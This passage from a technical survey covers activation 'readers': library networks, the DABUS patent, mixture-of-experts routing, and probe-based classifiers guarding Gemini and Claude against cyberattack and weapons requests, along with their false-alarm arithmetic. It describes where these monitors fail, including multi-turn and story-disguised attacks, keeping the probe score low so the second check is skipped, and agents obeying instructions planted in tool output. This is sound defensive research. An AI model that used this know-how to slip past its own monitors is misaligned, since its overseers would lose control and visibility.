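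### Library networks

Lee (2019), in *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks*, stores whole activity patterns and compares their proportions. Each output node of the library holds one pattern, divided by its length so that only its direction matters. The node's score is the cosine of the angle between its stored pattern and the current one:

score = (stored · current) / (|stored| × |current|).

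The score is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction. If the highest score in the library is below a threshold θ, the current pattern counts as novel and the library adds a node to store it.

Suppose the library contains only the pattern (3, 4) and θ is 0.9. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the node stores (0.6, 0.8).

| Current pattern | Divided by its length | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
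| (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 | match |
| (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 | match |
| (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | novel |

After the third pattern, the library has a second node, which stores (1, 0). If (5, 0) appears again, that node scores 1 and the pattern is no longer novel. The second row shows that the cosine ignores a vector's length. Doubling every activation doesn't change the score, but it could easily move the vector out of its box.

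A pattern counts as novel if its similarity to the stored patterns is below a threshold the designer chooses, so a higher threshold produces a larger library. The right threshold varies a lot between layers. For a 44-layer image network, Lee used thresholds between 0.18 and 0.34 at the first layer and between 0.8 and 0.94 at the last. A pattern with the same similarity score could therefore be novel at one layer and not at another.

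Lee then connected the library to a second set of outputs, one for each possible answer of the primary network. For every training image, each node strengthens its connection to the answer the primary network gave and weakens its connections to the others. The size of the change is exp(−(1 − score)/0.01), which is 1 for a perfect match but only 0.018 for a score of 0.96, so only nearly identical patterns have much effect. One pass through the training images is enough. To predict the answer to a new image, the library adds up the contributions of its three best-matching nodes for digits, or its eight best for colour photographs.

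Lee describes the resulting predictions as reliable on images that the library hadn't stored. They were better for digits than for photographs, and for digits they were better at later layers than at earlier ones. Lee takes this as evidence that the library identifies codes crucial to the primary network's decisions. That seems too strong, because networks of this type name nearly all MNIST digits correctly, so any good digit classifier would almost always agree with them. Predicting the primary network's mistakes would be a much better test, though even that would not show that the primary network relies on the same similarities as the library.

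Lee also used libraries at several layers to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. For normal images, the predictions from different layers mostly agree. For an adversarial image, the library at an early layer may still predict a 3 while the one at a late layer predicts an 8. Lee measured this agreement for 200 normal and 200 adversarial images from each dataset. For photographs, the AUROC was generally above 0.7, but a detector near 0.7 is too weak to rely on alone. The attacks targeted only the primary network, and an attacker who knew about the libraries could try to keep the layers in agreement.

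### Thaler's patent on chains of networks

A reader can apply the same idea to whole modules. Stephen Thaler applied for a patent on such a system, DABUS, in January 2015. Its name comes from the application's title, *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience* (Thaler, 2015). The US patent office granted the patent in September 2019 as US 10,423,875, under a new title, *Electro-optical device and method for identifying and inducing topological states* (Thaler, 2019).

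The primary network, which Thaler calls an "imagitron", is a large collection of small networks, or modules. Most modules are autoassociators, like the primary network in the blindsight simulation. A module's reconstruction error, the distance between its input and its output, is low for patterns similar to those it has learned. Random noise in the weights makes one module produce a pattern, which the system broadcasts to the others. A module with a low enough error on this pattern forms a chain with the first and broadcasts its own output, and the process repeats. If the modules keep learning while this happens, the same chain becomes more likely to form again.

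The reader is called the "thalamobot" after the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. In the main version, a screen displays each module's activation or reconstruction error, and a camera sends the picture to a second computer, where a novelty filter adapts to the usual activity and passes on only what has changed. One version divides a camera picture of 640 by 480 pixels into 4,800 squares and filters each with its own small network.

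The reader may also use the rhythm at which patterns appear. In Thaler's experiments with noisy networks, new patterns appeared more slowly and sporadically than remembered ones. Thaler measures this rhythm with D₀ = ln N₀ / ln N, where N is the number of rounds of noise the network took to produce N₀ successive patterns. If 100 patterns take 200 rounds, D₀ is 0.87, and if they take 1,000 rounds, it is 0.67. A low value suggests novelty, though Thaler regards a slow rhythm as a helpful but insufficient sign.

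The final stage detects "hot buttons", modules that stand for a good or bad outcome. Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, illustrates this with a toothbrush that DABUS might have invented. The modules for "hog whiskers", "embedded in" and "bamboo stalk" link up, and the chain continues through consequences such as "scrape teeth" and "remove food" to "avoid tooth decay". The system strengthens the chain's links if it includes a hot button for a good outcome, and adds noise or retrains modules to break up the chain if it includes one for a bad outcome.

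The application has 57 claims, and the following ones set out the main steps.

| Claims as filed | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that captures the states of a model, a filter that finds changes in them and a critic that judges the changes |
| 19–27 | Modules on one processor and the reader on another, linked for example by a screen and a camera or by a speaker and a microphone |
| 32–34, 39–42 | Feedback from the reader, which can raise the noise and reinforce or cancel chains |
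| 50 | Recognition of merit from the location, shape, links, error or activation of a pattern of modules |
| 57 | A system that detects the states of the modules and maps them to "at least one predetermined output pattern" |

Claim 57 comes closest to a reader with a fixed output set. It requires no novelty filter, critic or feedback, and it doesn't specify how the mapping is learned or how accurate it must be. Patent claims define the legal protection an applicant asks for rather than report experimental results, and applicants often narrow them before a patent is granted.

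The application describes two set-ups with 10,000 modules each. In the first, the modules memorised random eight-bit patterns, the screen showed their errors as shades of grey, and the reader turned the camera's picture into an output pattern. In the second, each module memorised a random four-note melody, and the chains often looped back to the opening theme to form a longer tune. Thaler doesn't report the reader's accuracy in either case or compare it with a simpler method. Imagination Engines also announced that it had scaled the system to trillions of artificial neurons and called it arguably the successor to deep learning, again without measurements. The patent therefore describes such a reader in detail but is not evidence that it works well.

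Thaler's main argument for the screen and camera is speed, since sending the full state of a large network over an ordinary connection could take billions of bytes. But the camera receives only one shade per module, which for 10,000 modules at 30 pictures a second is 300,000 bytes per second. Even the full colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels comes to about 28 million bytes per second, and a standard gigabit network cable can carry up to 125 million. Most of the saving at this size therefore comes from reducing each module to one shade, and an ordinary cable could carry those shades just as well. Thaler also allows for versions without a screen or camera.

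This reader's feedback changes the network it reads. An on/off reader can misclassify a scooter without affecting how the primary network processes the next one. If the final stage of DABUS wrongly identifies a useless chain as valuable, it strengthens the chain, which then forms more often and gives the reader more chances to repeat the error. A chain's frequent return is therefore poor evidence that the reader identified it correctly. In one version, the reader also suggests which module should join a chain next, based on earlier chains, so its predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

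Testing how well the reader recognises states would require disconnecting the feedback, freezing the modules and comparing the reader's outputs with independent labels. This should be feasible, because Imagination Engines specifies that the novelty filters send nothing back and that only the final stage intervenes. In *AI Inventorship* (Xie, 2023), Thaler also describes a later addition, "witness" networks that absorb the dominant chains and respond to keywords, pictures or sounds with related concepts. These outputs are more open-ended than a fixed list.

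### Routing inside mixture-of-experts models

Many language models contain modules that switch on and off. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several small networks called experts. A router scores each expert from the token's current activation vector, and only the experts with the highest scores run. Because each expert either runs or doesn't, the list of chosen experts is an on/off code that needs no cut-off for what counts as active.

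If harmful requests regularly activated particular experts, a reader could flag those requests from the list of active experts alone. Two relevant 2026 studies each give little support for this as a general method.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) examined Mixtral, which has 256 combinations of layer and expert. Activity was spread over a large share of them for both harmful and harmless prompts, and routing separated the two kinds only modestly. A second score, which uses gradients to estimate how much each expert matters to the result, was concentrated in far fewer experts, but its distribution was again similar for both kinds of prompt. The values are averages over only 10 prompts, so they don't establish a useful signal or rule one out.

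*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests that Mixtral may be an unusually hard case. The study measured how often each expert ran on harmful and on harmless prompts, and calculated the entropy of the differences. Higher entropy means that the difference is spread over more experts rather than concentrated in a few. The figures below are for prompts without a system prompt. The number of possible selections follows from the number of experts.

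| Model | Experts run per token | Possible selections per layer | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | about 4.4 billion | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 28 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

According to the study, a model with only a few large experts needs each of them to handle varied material, whereas smaller experts can specialise. This explanation fits the table, but three models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for it. The contrast also depends on the prompt. With the system prompt from Llama 2, the entropy over all chosen experts was 3.15 for both OLMoE and Mixtral.

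Even a strong difference between the two groups wouldn't guarantee an accurate reader, because entropy describes how the average difference is distributed over the experts, not how often a reader would be right about a single prompt. An expert that runs more often on harmful prompts might be responding to their topic, such as chemistry or computer security, and would then also run on harmless questions about that topic. A fair test would use harmful and harmless prompts on matched topics and count the reader's errors on prompts that weren't used to choose the experts.

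The advantage of recording routing rather than other patterns is that the primary network certainly uses it, since the router's choice determines which computations take place. But the router chooses experts based on the activation vector, so the list of experts can't contain any information that the vector lacks. A trained probe on the vector has access to everything that determined the routing at that layer, along with whatever the router ignored. Two prompts can also pass through the same experts and produce quite different results inside them.

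## Trained classifiers that turn activations into a fixed verdict

Training gives a probe one weight for each number in the activation vector, and the weighted sum determines the verdict, so the probe doesn't need a library of past states. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both extended this design to detect dangerous requests to their language models.

### From labelled examples to weights

The designer first collects examples and labels them, for instance 1 for prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack and 0 for other prompts. The primary network processes each prompt, and the designer saves the activation vector h from the chosen layer. For each vector, the probe computes a score

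z = w · h + b,

where w contains one weight per unit, w · h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The logistic function converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95 and a score of −3 gives 0.05. Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss, which for one example with label y is

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

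A probability of 0.95 costs 0.05 if the label is 1 but 3.0 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive.

In the simplest form of training, each example changes the weights by (y − p)h times a step size. The two hidden states of the four-unit network are (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0) with label 1 and (0, 0.8, 0, 0.8) with label 0. If all weights start at zero, both probabilities are 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first example adds half of its vector to w, and the second subtracts half of its vector. The weights become (0.45, −0.4, 0.35, −0.4), and the two changes to b cancel. The probabilities are now 0.66 and 0.35, and further steps move them towards 1 and 0.

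The loss of a linear probe is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Probes that pass h through a small neural network before the weighted sum don't have this guarantee, and their quality can vary considerably with their random initial weights. They may also do more of the recognition themselves.

A low training loss is weak evidence that a probe works. A probe on vectors of 5,120 numbers has 5,120 weights, so with only a few hundred training examples it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Designers therefore judge probes on examples held out from training.

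Positive examples are often scarce, especially for behaviour that a model rarely shows. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives, using many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. For spam, doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so detecting subtler misbehaviour might well require more real examples.

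### Which layer to read

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a tool for studying image networks. They trained separate probes on many layers of ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time, the one after the first block of layers 94%, and the one after the last block 31%. A later layer can't contain more information about the object than an earlier one, so the falling error shows that the network gradually rearranges the information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

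These probes predicted the same labels as the network itself, so the last layers unsurprisingly did best. But the last layers of a language model prepare the next token, and they aren't obviously the best place to detect a harmful request. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the best layer isn't known in advance. One can compare several layers on held-out examples, though this uses up some of the positive examples.

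Kramár and colleagues read Gemini's activations halfway through its layers. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed consistently well up to the final layer. The choice of where to read within a layer may matter even less than the choice of layer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components that add to it, and found that average AUROC differed by at most 0.004.

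Another option is to read every layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the vectors from all layers of Claude into one long vector and train a single linear probe on it. About 1.4% of a fixed set of attacks got past this probe, and versions with fewer layers always did worse. For OLMo 3 32B, such a probe would have 64 × 5,120 weights, or about 328,000, which is still tiny. The larger burden is training, which requires storing or recomputing 64 times as many activations as a single-layer probe would. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, instead trains one probe per layer and averages those whose training loss is below 0.6.

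### Turning thousands of token scores into one verdict

A linear probe scores each token separately, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 scores. The designer needs a rule that combines the scores z₁, …, zₙ into a single score.

The obvious rule is the mean, (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n, but it can dilute the scores of a short harmful request in a long text. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens contain a harmful request and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The mean is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, well below a threshold of 0 and barely above the −1 it would be without the request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observed this dilution in practice, and their mean probe did worse than the smallest language model they tested.

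A classifier can read only the last token instead of averaging over all of them. Each token's vector can draw on all earlier tokens, so the last one may already summarise the text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the last token gave the best result of four ways of combining tokens, with an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains. Averaging over all tokens lowered this by 0.099, and taking the maximum lowered it by 0.067. None of the texts was longer than 512 tokens, so the result may not carry over to long documents. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried adding a question about whether the text was harmful and reading the question's last token. This worked about as well as their best alternative but took more compute, because the primary network has to process the extra tokens.

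That alternative was an exponential moving average, which gives the most weight to recent tokens:

Eⱼ = α zⱼ + (1 − α) Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0.

The verdict depends on the highest value that the average Eⱼ reaches anywhere in the text. With α = 0.5, each new token counts for half of the average. If the ten harmful tokens come in the middle of the prompt, Eⱼ rises from −1 to 2 at the first harmful token and to 4.99 at the tenth.

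An attention probe learns which tokens should count most:

score = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · yᵢ) and vⱼ = v · yⱼ.

Here yⱼ is the token's activation vector, which Kramár and colleagues first pass through a small network. The learned vector q determines a token's weight, and the learned vector v determines its score. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. EleutherAI's *attention probes* also includes a learned bias toward tokens near the start or end of the text. The calculation takes little compute even while the model is generating text, because each new token only updates a running total for each head.

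Attention weights reduce dilution, but they don't remove it. They are always positive and add up to 1, so a very large number of unimportant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues developed for long prompts, replaces the average with a maximum. Each head h takes its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

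Their max-of-rolling-means probe first calculates an attention-weighted mean for every window of ten consecutive tokens, and then takes the highest:

score = maxₜ [ (aₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + aₜvₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ) ].

The table shows the results of all five rules for the earlier example, the same request in a much longer prompt, and a harmless prompt in which one token scores 5 by accident. In the attention probe, q · yⱼ is 4 for tokens that score 5 and 0 for the rest. MultiMax has one head, and the rolling means weight all tokens equally.

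| Rule | 10 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 10 harmful tokens in 900,000 | 1 accidental token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5) | 4.99 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 1.13 | −1.00 | −0.69 |
| MultiMax | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Max of rolling means | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

With a threshold of 0, only the rolling means give the right verdict in all three cases. The attention probe detects the request among 1,000 tokens but misses it among 900,000. q · yⱼ would have to be about 6.8 higher for the harmful tokens to compensate for the extra length, and training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large difference.

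The moving average and MultiMax have the opposite weakness. A maximum can rise but never fall as the text gets longer, so false alarms become more likely. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental high score, the chance of at least one such score is 0.1% in 1,000 tokens and 59% in 900,000.

Such accidents aren't purely random either. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that reacted mainly to keywords and flagged players' discussions of game strategy as harmful. A window of ten tokens helps only if the surrounding words score low. Learned attention weights can also undo some of the protection. If the accidental token has the same high attention weight as in the table's attention example, its window's mean is 4.15 instead of −0.40. If a harmful request is spread thinly over the text, no single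 window contains much of it.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose this task partly because such requests closely resemble those made for legitimate security work. Their test sets include ordinary prompts and "hard negatives", such as questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. The attacks include direct requests, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

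The 3,175 training examples included no long prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000. The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole software repositories to short requests. A harmful request could come before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

The researchers trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. They used the same data to choose each probe's threshold. The error is a weighted average of the error rates on the different datasets:

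error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. This weighting reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic. The table shows selected results.

| Reader | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
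|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Trained with rolling means, used with MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 2.50% |
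| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The results are close to what the arithmetic predicts. The mean linear probe and the attention probe detect short attacks reasonably well but miss nearly all of the long ones. The moving average and MultiMax catch almost every long attack but flag many harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues say at one point that the attention probe triggers too often on long prompts, but in their table it raises no false alarms on them and misses 87.88% of attacks.

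The researchers chose the max-of-rolling-means probe for their further experiments. They estimate that it would beat the standard attention probe more than 99% of the time if they trained 100 versions of each and kept the best. The design affected the error much more than the random starting weights did. The median version of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe, whereas picking the best version instead of the median one lowered the error by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

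A designer could also solve the length problem by training on long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained this way had the lowest error of any probe, 2.38%, but training took 22 times the resources. At 5,120 numbers per token, a 900,000-token prompt produces 4.6 billion numbers at one layer, and the full set of long prompts didn't fit into the memory of Google's AI chips. A suitable rule for combining tokens seems to provide most of the benefit without training on long prompts.

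The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and arrived at rules similar to MultiMax. The best design had an error of 2.53%, practically the same as the selected probe's. The scores that guided the search included results on long attacks, so this isn't quite a case of learning from short prompts alone.

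### Do the probes beat the language models?

Kramár and colleagues write that the probe trained with rolling means and used with MultiMax "outperforms all LLMs", but in their table its weighted error is 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The latest version of the paper still contains both the sentence and the table. The printed errors don't exactly match the stated weights. Applying those weights to the table's nine error rates gives about 3.6% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, so Flash still has the lower error.

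The sentence may be left over from an earlier weighting, in which a missed attack counted only a fifth as much. With those weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. But the version named in the sentence had an error of 0.95%, slightly higher than Pro's. Which reader is best therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a false alarm.

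How the probe compares with Flash also depends on the kind of attack. The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. But the probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, and Flash only 13.51%. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories that hide the request. The probe missed 42.46% of these and Flash 20.65%. A safer claim is that the probe comes close to the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. It is hardly a reliable defence against someone trying to evade it, and the researchers say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

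### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade combines the probe, which takes little compute, with a language model, which is more accurate. The designer sets two thresholds for the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold count as harmless, those above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to the language model. If the probe uses c₁ units of compute per prompt, the language model uses c₂, and a share f of prompts falls in between, the average compute per prompt is c₁ + f × c₂.

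Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error when a probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using either one alone gave worse results, as did sending more cases to Flash. A cascade of the two could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Adding a weaker probe to a stronger language model can improve on the language model alone because the two make different mistakes. Flash flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives, for example, while the selected probe flagged only 6.71%. If the probe confidently clears a prompt that Flash would have wrongly flagged, the cascade avoids the error. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw the same effect with Claude, but warn that it may not hold against attackers, since anyone who finds a way to keep the probe's score low avoids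 the language model's check.

### Anthropic's probe for Claude

Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the Gemini system, it combines a probe with a language model.

| | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Help with cyberattacks | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
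| Text covered | The prompt | The prompt and the reply, while the model is writing it |
| Layers | One, halfway through | All |
| Rule for combining tokens | Highest mean of any ten consecutive tokens | Mean of 16 tokens in training, moving average in use |
| Second stage | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task |
| Cases passed on | About 8% of test cases | About 5.5% of real traffic |

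Having the probe read a reply as it appears complicates training, because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one later turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm for the shared beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by exp(z̄), where z̄ is the mean score of the last 16 tokens, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

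If a harmful exchange has 90 tokens with a mean score of −4 followed by 10 with a mean score of 3, the 90 harmless tokens carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the probe incurs very little penalty for rating them as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores, which are most likely to cause a false alarm. The weighting and the 16-token mean each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using them together worked best.

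The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack earlier systems, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It did almost as well as a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the same task. They estimate that an all-layer probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even the small Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion.

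Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than averaging two language-model classifiers. The researchers suggest that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers miss, since its scores agreed less closely with theirs. They chose the weights for the average using the test data, which would normally inflate the result, but this probably matters little here because equal weights worked nearly as well.

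The final system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is above a threshold, the Haiku classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the verdict depends on a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier). In the Gemini cascade, the verdict on cases passed to the language model depends only on that model. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange, and *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

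The evidence that the final system is more secure is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious vulnerability. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier cascade without a probe. That rate would give 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The results do suggest that the probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth of the earlier cascade's without making it noticeably easier to break.

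### Labels for parts of a conversation

A probe can also learn when harm begins from labels on smaller pieces of text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide conversations between users and AI agents into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation, and to label each chunk as harmful or safe. A harmful request and the refusal that follows it therefore get different labels. The researchers, who work at Reflection AI, trained a probe for the company's Beam model on more than a million of these chunks.

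Their probe replaces the fixed rules for combining tokens with a small recurrent network. After each token, this network updates a short list of numbers that carries information from earlier in the conversation, and a weighted sum of these numbers gives the current score. The computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets. The probe has about 350,000 trainable weights.

The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, using a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations in the validation data. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. This lead over a text monitor is much bigger than any probe had in the Gemini study, but the test probably favoured the probe. The same labelling procedure produced the probe's training and test labels, so the probe could learn that procedure's particular criteria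 for harm. The procedure also left a chunk unlabelled when its checks gave conflicting results, which removed many of the most ambiguous cases from the comparison.

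## Thresholds, false alarms and running a reader on a live system

Whether a probe would make a good alarm depends on the shares of harmful and harmless text it flags, but also on how rare harmful requests are and what happens after an alarm.

### Thresholds and AUROC

A reader with two outputs raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that score at or below it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

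In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold. It counts every pair of a harmful and a harmless case equally, so a small group of harmless cases with very high scores hardly lowers it, even though those cases matter most for an alarm.

Suppose an operator can accept false alarms on 1% of harmless requests and has two readers, A and B, both with an AUROC of 0.95. With reader A, every harmful request scores higher than 95% of harmless requests, but the remaining 5% of harmless requests score higher still. With reader B, 90% of harmful requests score higher than every harmless one, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as harmless requests, so the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, reader A catches no harmful requests and reader B catches about 90% of them.

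### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a reader catches 95% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.5%. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the reader catches 95. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are therefore right. In general, if r is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), d the share of those that the reader catches and f its false positive rate, then

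share of alarms that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

This share is also called precision. The table shows what happens when one of the three numbers changes.

| Harmful requests per million | Share caught | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.5% | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
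| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value raises precision about eightfold, while catching every harmful request barely improves it. The first and last rows could describe the same reader, with the same AUROC, on two different services.

*HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that check the references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms. A flag raises the probability that a reference is bad from 2% to 4.0%.

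Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review. In the first row of the table, blocking every flagged request would refuse 5,000 harmless ones. Reviewing all 5,095 alarms by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 425 hours and find 95 harmful requests. If the alarm instead passes the request to a language model for a second check, as in the Gemini cascade, that model has to check only 0.5% of the traffic.

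*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because operators rarely know the true one. It also warns that a reader tested on deliberately difficult harmless cases may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than it did in testing. Reflection AI used such cases to set its probe's 5% limit on false alarms, so that figure could be too pessimistic. Operators can also run the reader only before high-value actions, such as large bank transfers, where attacks make up a bigger share of the cases.

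### Setting a threshold in advance

The operator has to choose the threshold before seeing live traffic. Operators usually score a separate set of harmless cases, called the calibration set, and place the threshold near the top of those scores. If the set is too small, it may by chance contain none of the harmless cases that score highest.

Gao calculates how many harmless cases are needed to set a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The actual false positive rate can exceed 5% only if all m scores come from the lower 95% of harmless scores, which has a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. This bound first falls below 5% at m = 59, so a designer needs at least 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. For a rate of 10%, 29 are enough. By the same formula, the 0.01% rate in the table would require about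 30,000. The cases must also resemble the live traffic, which a larger calibration set doesn't guarantee.

A further complication is that a reader may check the same task many times, for example before each action of an AI agent. If each check has a false positive rate p and the n checks err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a reader wrongly flags 5% of checks on harmless tasks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 23% for 5 checks, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Errors on the same task probably tend to occur together, and if they always occurred together, the chance would stay at 5%. The designer therefore has to measure directly how often the reader interrupts a harmless task, because the error rate of a single check doesn't determine it.

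### What activations add to the visible text

Gao compared three kinds of reader in four settings. One used only the visible text, one used activations, and a joint reader combined the two. The settings differ in what the reader had to predict:

- whether an input describes a high-stakes situation;
- whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything;
- whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output (a test called AgentDojo);
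- whether an agent will fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relations (part of ST-WebAgentBench).

Gao set the thresholds on calibration data for false positive budgets of 5% and 10%, then applied them unchanged to the test data. In the table, "flagged" means the share of harmless or negative cases that set off an alarm, and "caught" means the share of target cases that did.

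| Setting | Reader | AUROC | Flagged / caught, 5% budget | Flagged / caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
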